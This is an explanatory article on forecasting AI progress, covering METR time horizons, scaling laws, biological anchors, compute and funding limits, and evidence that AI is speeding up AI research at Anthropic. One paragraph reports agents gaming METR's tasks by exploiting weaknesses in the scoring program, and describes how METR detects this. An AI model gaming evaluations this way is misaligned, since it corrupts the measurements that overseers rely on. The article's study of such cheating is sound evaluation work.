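A forecaster can convert such a gap into time. Going from a two-minute time horizon to an hour takes about five doublings. If the horizons in both domains double every 130 days, the domain with the shorter horizon is about 21 months behind, and if they double every 196 days, it is more than two and a half years behind. The calculation doesn't hold if the domain that is behind also improves more slowly, which is plausible where computers can't easily grade the work. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but neither result gives a time horizon to extrapolate.

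Even within one kind of task, the measured horizon depends on the test conditions. *Think Fast* measures horizons when models must answer without first reasoning in writing. Using data up to April 2026, it predicted a horizon of more than 7 minutes by 2028 and about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra has probably reached 15 to 40 minutes already, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. That estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all the tasks, but it probably reached this level years earlier than *Think Fast* predicted.

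### Exponential, faster, or levelling off

METR has fitted an exponential trend to task length from the start. For models up to March 2025, it compared the exponential with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which grows faster than an exponential and reaches infinity on a definite date. The exponential fitted much better than either.

The case for faster growth starts from the fact that people, like AI agents, are less likely to succeed at longer tasks. If an agent's chance of success falls more slowly than theirs as tasks get longer, it eventually overtakes them and stays ahead at every greater length. Its horizon relative to people would then be infinite, which steady exponential growth can never reach. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* includes a defence of this argument, claiming that by Claude Opus 4.5, models' chance of success fell with task length at roughly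 the same rate as people's. It also concedes that the trend is noisy and became statistically significant across companies only with that model.

Doubling times have shortened, as this argument predicts. But they would also have shortened if reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024, had caused a single speed-up, with steady exponential growth before and after. Under continuing acceleration, the next doublings would take less than 89 days, but under a single speed-up they would not. Testing this requires accurate measurements of time horizons above 16 hours, which the old test can't provide.

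Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that the same data could equally well reflect growth that is about to level off. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models up to November 2025. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, so on this view growth had already begun to slow. The S-shaped curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

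That comparison favours the S-curve because Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithms of the time horizons. When errors are measured in minutes, the few newest models almost entirely determine which curve fits better. Overestimating GPT-2's two-second horizon by a factor of 30 adds an error of about one minute, while being off by a tenth on GPT-5's adds about 14 minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and say they want to show how fragile the exponential forecast is rather than offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

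Later models show that the simple S-curve was wrong. An S-curve of this kind is steepest at exactly half its maximum. The best models around June 2025, when this curve is steepest, had horizons of roughly an hour and a half to two hours on METR's original test, so the curve levels off at three to four hours. On version 1.1, o3, one of those models, has a horizon of 2.0 hours, which still puts the ceiling at about four hours. Ge and colleagues dated their paper 9 February 2026. Eleven days later METR added Claude Opus 4.6, which it now puts at 12 hours, and in May it added Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

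Their more detailed model is harder to dismiss. It treats an AI system's horizon as the product of two abilities, basic ability and reasoning, each with its own S-curve. The product can look exponential as long as a new technology starts improving quickly when an older one levels off. In the fit, basic ability grows fastest in November 2024 and reasoning in June 2026. The model's forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flatten.

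METR's 196-day trend, extended from the last model in its data, gives a task length of about six hours for July 2026. Reasoning was then near half its maximum, so the product could rise to little more than double that, or perhaps 12 to 15 hours. Mythos Preview had apparently passed this level before the plateau was due to begin. Progress since July also shows no sign of a plateau. Epoch AI's index kept rising, and the horizon without written reasoning jumped. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update found some abilities still growing exponentially.

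These results refute the dates predicted by the levelling-off hypothesis, but not its claim that progress will level off. Refitting the same model to newer data could produce a later plateau. METR objects to such fits because the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. For the same reason, a good exponential fit can't rule out a ceiling. Ge and colleagues are right that extending the exponential means assuming developers will keep finding improvements as large as reasoning.

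The argument about curves also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models by letting the relation between human time and difficulty for AI take any smooth shape. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

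A trend fitted to 2023 through early 2025 has not so far overestimated later growth, though it still could, because record horizons crossed the easy stretch in those years. The horizon doubled about every 97 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at one hour, and Opus 4.6, at twelve hours, a range entirely beyond the easy stretch. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours, the horizon doubled about every 144 days, still faster than the trend since 2019.

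Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more radical objection that there is no scale of AI ability on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. Without such a scale, one cannot say that ability grows exponentially, and the same progress can produce differently shaped curves when measured by a benchmark score, an index or a time horizon. This undermines claims that AI is "accelerating" in general. It is less of a problem for a forecast that AI will complete tasks of a given length on a given test, which doesn't require a scale of true ability.

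### Objections to the tasks and the timings

The most damaging objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work, with clear instructions and a definite measure of success. METR accepts this, and its own studies found that agents do worse on messier tasks and that maintainers reject many code changes that pass automatic tests.

OpenAI now publishes figures from its own research, where its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents' performance as uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks related to running trained models. These results suggest a 50% horizon of around two hours in real research, whereas METR's test had already given an older model a horizon of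 at least 16 hours.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap at 80% reliability. He estimates that the best model of September 2026 would have had a horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's test. That is 133 times his central estimate for work inside OpenAI, about 12 minutes, and 177 times his estimate for Google, about 9 minutes.

However, Naam estimated the 26.7 hours rather than measuring them. He converted scores on Epoch AI's index into horizons, far above the range where METR's test is reliable. When he compares the same models in both settings, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. Naam also notes the objection that some real tasks may be impossible. Such tasks would especially distort an 80% horizon, because even a perfect agent could never exceed 80% if a fifth of tasks at every length were impossible.

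A real gap of about 40 times would still amount to 5.3 doublings. AI would then reach a given horizon in real work almost two years later than on METR's test if horizons double every 130 days, and almost three years later if they double every 196. This assumes that both horizons grow at the same rate. Naam argues that they don't, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence, but if the difference persists, METR's doubling times will be a poor guide to real work, even if they are accurate for the test.

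METR's shortage of long tasks affects more than the 16-hour limit. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in version 1.1 have measured human times, and the rest have estimates. According to emptysqua.re, people also had an eight-hour limit, which makes very long tasks hard to time. *How to game the METR plot* points out that there are also few tasks of two to four hours, and that many of these are of one type. A company could lengthen its model's measured horizon by training it on that type of work, without making it better at long tasks in general. METR has responded mainly by adding tasks. Doubling the number of long tasks in version 1.1 cut the upper end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

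The professionals METR timed were new to each task. Someone who already knew the program would usually finish faster, so METR's human times are probably too long for an experienced employee. METR suggests reading a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. The horizon is accurate on that reading, but it is little help in predicting when AI will match an engineer who has spent years on the same code.

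Errors in the human times affect the horizon much more than its growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertain human times instead of exact ones. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. Horizons were less stable:

- Counting people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, lengthened them by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

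A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at 130 days per doubling, which is a modest shift for a forecast that reaches to 2030. But ErnestScribbler couldn't use the public data to test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. If it did, the times for those tasks are too short, so recent horizons are underestimated and the true doubling time is shorter than METR's estimate.

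Cheating can inflate agents' scores, because an agent can sometimes pass a task by exploiting a weakness in the scoring program, for example by finding the expected answer instead of calculating it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that METR found many such cases when it reviewed GPT-5's attempts. METR now uses language models, keywords and manual checks to search attempts for signs of cheating, and several people review the suspicious ones before it settles the scores. It has also rewritten or dropped tasks that were easy to cheat on.

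Reviewing runs for cheating can't remove all the uncertainty. Cheating that nobody notices makes the measured horizon too long. Counting a detected case as a failure can make it too short, because the agent might have solved the task honestly if it hadn't found the shortcut. With so few long tasks, a few of these decisions can noticeably change a leading model's horizon.

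## Forecasting from computing power, data and money

A trend line through past scores can't show when the cause of the trend is about to run out, so some forecasters project the causes instead. Developers have improved AI mainly by training models with more computing power (compute), more data and better methods, and outsiders can track much of the spending on the first two. They can also predict some of the growth in compute, because the largest data centres take about two years to build. Predicting what AI will be able to do with that compute is harder.

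### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a model will do from the resources used to train it. Researchers train many models of different sizes and fit a curve to the results. The best-known formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which researchers at DeepMind used more than 400 models:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. A model that always gave the correct token a 10% chance would have a loss of 2.3, the negative natural logarithm of 0.1. *E* is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The researchers chose *A*, *B*,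 *α* and *β* to fit the data.

Both exponents are around a third. If they were exactly a third, eight times as many parameters would halve the second term, and eight times as much text would halve the third term. Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so halving both terms would take 64 times as much compute. Progress along a scaling law is predictable, but each further halving of these terms would multiply the compute needed by another 64.

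The formula also shows how to divide a fixed budget between size and text. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter, which DeepMind used for its Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Earlier models such as GPT-3 had only one or two tokens per parameter, so they were too large for the amount of text they learned from. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the ratio is best only for reducing loss during training. Because smaller models cost less to run, developers now often train them on much more text.

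Extrapolating the formula a long way is risky. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling* found that the original fitted values needed revising. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened between the models used to fit it and the models being predicted.

### Effective compute and the three steps

A scaling law describes one way of training, but developers keep finding better ones. Effective compute accounts for these improvements by multiplying training compute by the gain from better algorithms and, in practice, better data. If a model trained with 10^25 operations performs as well as one trained with 3 × 10^25 operations using older methods, its effective compute is 3 × 10^25 operations.

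A forecast then takes three steps:

1. Project the inputs. Multiply the yearly growth in spending, in operations per dollar and in the length of training runs to get the growth in training compute. Multiply that by the yearly gain from better software to get *g*, the growth in effective compute.
2. Assume how much effective compute the capability needs, as a multiple *R* of today's.
3. Find when the two meet. The wait in years is ln *R* / ln *g*.

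The first step is based on data, but the second is largely guesswork because nobody knows how much compute a capability needs until a model has that capability.

### The biological anchors report

In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra when human-level AI would arrive, as Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts. Cotra used biology to estimate the computing power needed. Several of her estimates started from the computing capacity of the human brain and varied with how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. Another used all the computation in animals' nervous systems over evolutionary history. Her weighted average of these "anchors" gave a median date in the early 2050s.

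Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* reviewed Cotra's report in 2026 and found that its strangest part, the highest and lowest anchors, barely affected the forecast because they roughly cancelled out. Cotra's estimates of spending and chip prices were close. Her main error was underestimating the gain from better algorithms, which she put at about 30% a year. Later data from Epoch AI suggested 200%. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, she expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, when it actually grew by a factor of 10.7.

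The AI of 2020 fell short of the requirement by a factor of around a trillion (10^12). Growth of 3.6 times a year would close that gap in about 22 years, and growth of 10.7 times a year would close it in about 12. The real model is more complicated because it gives weight to many possible requirements. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model, the forecast was 2030 instead of 2043.

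Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part she had studied least. Her main source measured how much compute image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a famous model from 2012. The requirement halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for human-level AI, because researchers can't directly optimize for something nobody has built. But an old model's performance is an easy target that leaves few improvements to find, and progress at the frontier was faster. Even the unadjusted 68% would only have shortened the 22 years to about 18.

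Cotra's range was also too narrow. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn blamed this on the model's use of single values instead of ranges for important inputs. A reader commented on Astral Codex Ten that social pressure might have pulled the forecast towards a respectable date, in which case Cotra would have adjusted some other input if this one had been right. Scott Alexander, who wrote the review, replied that she had hardly any other studies to choose from. The reader's suspicion is hard to test, but it applies to any forecast with so many adjustable inputs.

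Current forecasting models replace the biological anchors with measurements of AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder in three ways: from time horizons, from how much AI speeds up programmers, and from AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but less so than agreement between independent forecasts, because all three rely on the same model of how compute and software grow.

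### An example with current rates

Suppose matching experts in some domain takes 1,000 times today's effective compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The gain from software is much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates for the first stage of training, with central values from 3 to 20 times a year. Its own guess for all training is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

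The table's starting point is December 2026. The 3.6 and 2.5 in the first column are slower growth rates for training compute that could result from the limits discussed below.

| Growth in training compute per year | Gain from software per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Requirement met | Delay if requirement is 10 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 10 times | 50 times | September 2028 | 7 months |
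| 5 times | 3 times | 15 times | June 2029 | 10 months |
| 3.6 times | 3 times | 10.8 times | October 2029 | 12 months |
| 2.5 times | 3 times | 7.5 times | May 2030 | 14 months |
| 2.5 times | 2 times | 5 times | March 2031 | 17 months |

A tenfold error in the estimated compute requirement moves the forecast date by about a year, which is why Cotra's odd anchors mattered less than her growth rate. But the estimate could easily be off by more than tenfold. If the domain needs a million times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the date moves from June 2029 to early 2032.

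The software figures are uncertain partly because companies seldom disclose how much compute they use. Researchers usually look for models that reach the same score with less compute, and often have only a handful to compare. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses this approach. Catching up is easier than leading, though, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, which makes the small model cheaper to build but doesn't help anyone build the first model of its kind. *The Price of Progress* (2025) started from the falling price of using AI, removed the effects of competition and cheaper chips, and estimated that software efficiency grows about threefold a year.

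A gain of 10 times a year also looks suspiciously high over long periods. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be nearly a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although their designs are fairly similar. Better data may explain much of the difference. Another explanation is that some improvements help more at larger scales. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI discusses, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

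If the second explanation is right, it isn't safe to multiply the two growth rates as if they were independent. Part of the measured software gain would have come from growth in compute, so a slowdown in compute would slow software progress too. The dates in the last two rows of the table would then be too early. AI that does AI research could, however, make them earlier by speeding up the search for better methods.

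### Can the inputs keep growing until 2030?

The most detailed study of the physical limits is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, from August 2024. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, a jump similar to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The study estimated the largest run that each constraint would allow:

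| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power from sites across the United States | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency is the time signals take to pass through the model and between chips. Some training steps must happen one after another, so adding chips eventually stops making training faster.

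Power is likely to run short first. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 chips that needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations is 5,000 times as large, but Epoch AI expected more efficient chips, less precise arithmetic and longer training to cut the power needed per operation by a factor of 24. The run would then need about 200 times as much power, or around 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI guessed that the American company with the most power available could supply about 8 gigawatts for one run.

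That guess now looks cautious. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the company expects at least 10 in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Not all of that would be available for one training run, but the company would have three more years to expand.

Construction is also roughly on schedule. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit of comparison. A training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would need about 10 million H100s for nine months, if they used 8-bit arithmetic and reached 40% of their top speed. Epoch AI found in June that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a large enough site would exist in mid-2028. Meta's Hyperion site, planned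 to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, implies slower growth, but that pace would still reach 10 million in 2029.

Data is harder to judge. At 20 tokens per parameter, the scaling law implies a model with about 41 trillion parameters and 820 trillion tokens of training data. Epoch AI estimated that between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion tokens would be available by 2030, including images, video and repeated use of the same text. The run would exceed the low estimate but use only 4% of the high one. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, is more pessimistic. It projects that the largest run will grow from about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in 2026 to 2 × 10^28 in 2028, when developers would have less than a quarter of the data they need. AI-written text could fill part of the gap, as could training on tasks with checkable answers, which depends more on a supply of problems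 than on text.

Training time could be the first limit to take effect. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have become 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer would do better to start later with improved chips and methods. On the current trend, companies will reach that limit around 2027. If the other trends continued, growth in training compute would then slow from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times, the rate in the third row of the example.

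Chip supply could cause a further slowdown. So far, the leading companies have expanded faster than the industry as a whole. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the total at the end of that year. If they started at 20% and kept quadrupling their compute each year while the total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years and would then have to slow to the industry's pace. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, though they aren't statistically significant.

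Serving customers uses the same chips as training models. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, so companies may be tempted to serve paying users instead of training larger models.

The physical evidence therefore favours continued growth until 2030, but probably not by a factor of 5 every year. If growth slowed to a factor of 2.5 a year, the example's date would move past the end of 2029.

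### Can companies keep paying?

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is roughly quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is roughly tripling, according to Epoch AI.

Revenue has grown quickly too. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion, though Epoch AI thinks the company almost certainly can't keep up that pace. Anthropic has used its growth to secure more compute. In April it signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google, and it has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. These contracts are evidence that the build-out will continue, but Anthropic may struggle to pay for them if its revenue grows more slowly than it expects.

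The large cloud companies are running out of cash to reinvest. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, so they would have to fund any further increase from savings or borrowing. AI companies also depend on one another for income. For example, xAI rents data centres to its competitor Anthropic, so xAI would lose money too if Anthropic ran into trouble.

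AI spending also cannot rise without limit. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading companies have absorbed most of the world's AI compute, fourfold annual growth in compute would require this spending to more than double each year, even with better chips. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

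A financial crash would be more likely to delay progress than to stop it. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that a rich company such as Google would buy its failed rivals' data centres cheaply and carry on, losing perhaps a year or two. A reader objects that investment in new chip factories would stop, so capacity would no longer grow exponentially. If a crash froze training compute for two years while software kept improving threefold each year, the date in the example with 15-fold growth would slip by 14 months, from June 2029 to about September 2030. If software also slowed without new compute, the delay could approach the full two years.

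### From lower loss to ability in a domain

Forecasts of effective compute don't directly predict performance in a domain such as mathematics or law. A lower loss means that a model predicts text better on average, but it doesn't show which abilities have improved. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On others, performance got worse, rose and then fell, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden jump. Sudden jumps are the worst case for forecasters because they can't be foreseen from the results of small models.

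Details of the experiment could even change the pattern. On a test of common-sense questions, one research team's models improved steadily while another's improved and then declined, possibly because the teams used different numbers of answer options. Both teams used models that are small by current standards, so the figure of 18 out of 46 may not hold for frontier models.

Compute can also be a poor predictor of performance when developers change how they use it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that OpenAI got better results from additional training after the text-prediction stage. GPT-5 scored well above GPT-4.5 on Epoch AI's capability index, so a forecast based on training compute alone would have ranked them in the wrong order.

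The best reply is to skip the loss and predict scores directly from compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did this at Apple with 130 training experiments and twelve benchmarks. Their formula is

−ln *Q* = *A* / *C*^*α*

where *Q* is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing, *C* is training compute, and *A* and *α* differ between benchmarks. Suppose a model scores 20% and *α* is 0.3. With 10 times the compute the formula gives 45%, with 100 times 67%, and with 1,000 times 82%. This is how a forecaster could replace a guess about a domain's requirement with an estimate.

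Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller models and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest, on arithmetic word problems, was 5.6. But if compute grows fivefold a year, it increases by a factor of 6.7 in only 14 months. The researchers also kept the training data and methods the same, while companies change both. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss, too, tracks ability reliably as long as the training data stays the same.

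More flexible methods can forecast scores that don't follow a simple curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's scores on 66 tasks from its results earlier in training. The network's average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested whether the link between compute and performance holds when methods change. Using thousands of publicly available models that different developers had adapted in different ways, they estimated the score that 98% of models stay below for each amount of compute. They then checked this limit against models released in the following months. On four of six benchmarks, including tests of knowledge and reasoning, the share of new models below the limit stayed within 2 percentage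 points of 98%. On competition mathematics the limit kept rising, so the same compute produced higher scores as methods improved. The test covered only amounts of compute that earlier models had used, so it doesn't show that the limits hold for models trained with more compute.

Compute is therefore a fairly good guide to scores on some established benchmarks over a year or so. Forecasts based on it would have underestimated progress in mathematics, where training on checkable problems brought large gains. Newer models have scored no better than older ones at judging research proposals, so forecasters have no curve from which to estimate the compute required and have to guess it, as Cotra did.

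## When AI speeds up AI research

AI research is itself a domain, and AI that does part of it can speed up the development of later models, which may then do more of it. Trend lines and compute forecasts usually assume instead that people set the pace of AI progress. A faster pace would also mean that AI reaches human-level performance sooner in other domains. In the invented example of a contract review test, the best model caught up with the lawyers after about 21 months of steady progress. At twice the pace, it would need about 10 months.

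Until November 2026, outsiders mostly had to guess how strong this feedback was. That month METR published a study of Anthropic, and several prominent forecasts changed within days.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A small METR team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the data covered unreleased models, but METR didn't ask to try them.

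METR analyzed Anthropic's scores on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its main analysis, the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), the new trend is about 29 points a year, which implies that the old one was about 15.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks varies, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

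The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. The interviews point to both AI and other factors. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

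METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including measures of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers speed up. METR therefore based its conclusion on more than the published index scores, but readers can't check most of that evidence and have to trust METR's interpretation of it. METR concedes that the evidence often had several plausible interpretations.

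Others have proposed different explanations for the public evidence. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from training models to reason, a year later. This could also explain the lower estimate for all developers, since OpenAI was already improving at the faster pace. dprkay finds that the scores also fit a one-off jump with the larger Claude Mythos model, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before.

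If Anthropic benefited late from reasoning, its pace should now stay roughly constant at the higher level, but if AI is doing more and more of the research, the pace should keep increasing. One year of scores is too little to tell which explanation is right, so METR's guess of 80% is based largely on the evidence it couldn't publish.

Anthropic's safety policy also uses a factor of two. It sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August the company said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was worded with less certainty, and METR calculated from that version's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),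 METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

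Her argument has two steps. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms, and AI researchers speed up only the algorithms. If compute supplies a share *s* of normal progress and continues to grow at its normal rate, then making total progress *T* times as fast requires algorithmic progress to be *a* times as fast, where

*a* = (*T* − *s*) / (1 − *s*)

Epoch AI estimates that training compute contributes a fivefold gain each year and software a tenfold gain. On a log scale, compute therefore supplies about 40% of progress (ln 5 / ln 50 ≈ 0.41). If compute growth stays the same, doubling the overall rate of progress requires software progress to be about 2.7 times as fast, or (2 − 0.4) / 0.6. Cotra estimates roughly 2.5 to 3 times.

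The second step is that finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two count equally, in a standard economic formula known as Cobb–Douglas:

algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its normal path, quadrupling labour only doubles algorithmic progress. The labour uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the people who use it, must therefore be the square of *a*. The table applies both steps to several rates of total progress, with compute supplying 40% of the normal rate.

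| Total progress, relative to normal | Algorithmic progress needed | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.2 times | 4.7 times |
| 2 times | 2.7 times | 7.1 times |
| 3 times | 4.3 times | 19 times |

The required uplift also rises. Researchers who work faster use up the easy improvements sooner, and each further one takes more work. The number of human researchers grows at about the same rate as before, so AI has to supply the extra labour. Cotra's central guess is that the necessary uplift reaches about 10 after several months of faster progress. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would help much less, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person.

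The result depends heavily on the inputs. If better software improves AI threefold a year instead of tenfold, compute supplies 59% of normal progress. Doubling total progress then takes a labour uplift of about 12, even before the easy improvements run out. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as its normal growth would have provided, the figure of 7.1 in the table falls to about 3.6. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that more compute for experiments is a likely cause.

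METR's result surprised people. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Under the formula, that corresponds to a labour uplift of about 1.6 to 2.3, close to what technical workers were reporting in the spring. Mowshowitz changed his own view only slightly, because Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's assessment.

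### Measuring uplift directly

Researchers have tried to measure uplift by asking people, by counting their output and by running experiments. The answers disagree widely.

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. Cotra notes that this closely matches her estimate of 10. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, since employees voted with emoji reactions. Employees may also have been thinking of the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose programming takes half of a researcher's week and AI makes it 12 times as fast, while meetings, planning and waiting for results take as long as before. The week's work then takes 54% of a week, so the researcher is only 1.8 times as fast overall.

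Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition of uplift. AI provides a fourfold uplift if Anthropic would be equally happy with its AI tools or with technical staff who had no AI but did every kind of work four times as fast. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had reached that level. Cotra's formula requires uplift in this strict sense, so faster programming alone isn't enough.

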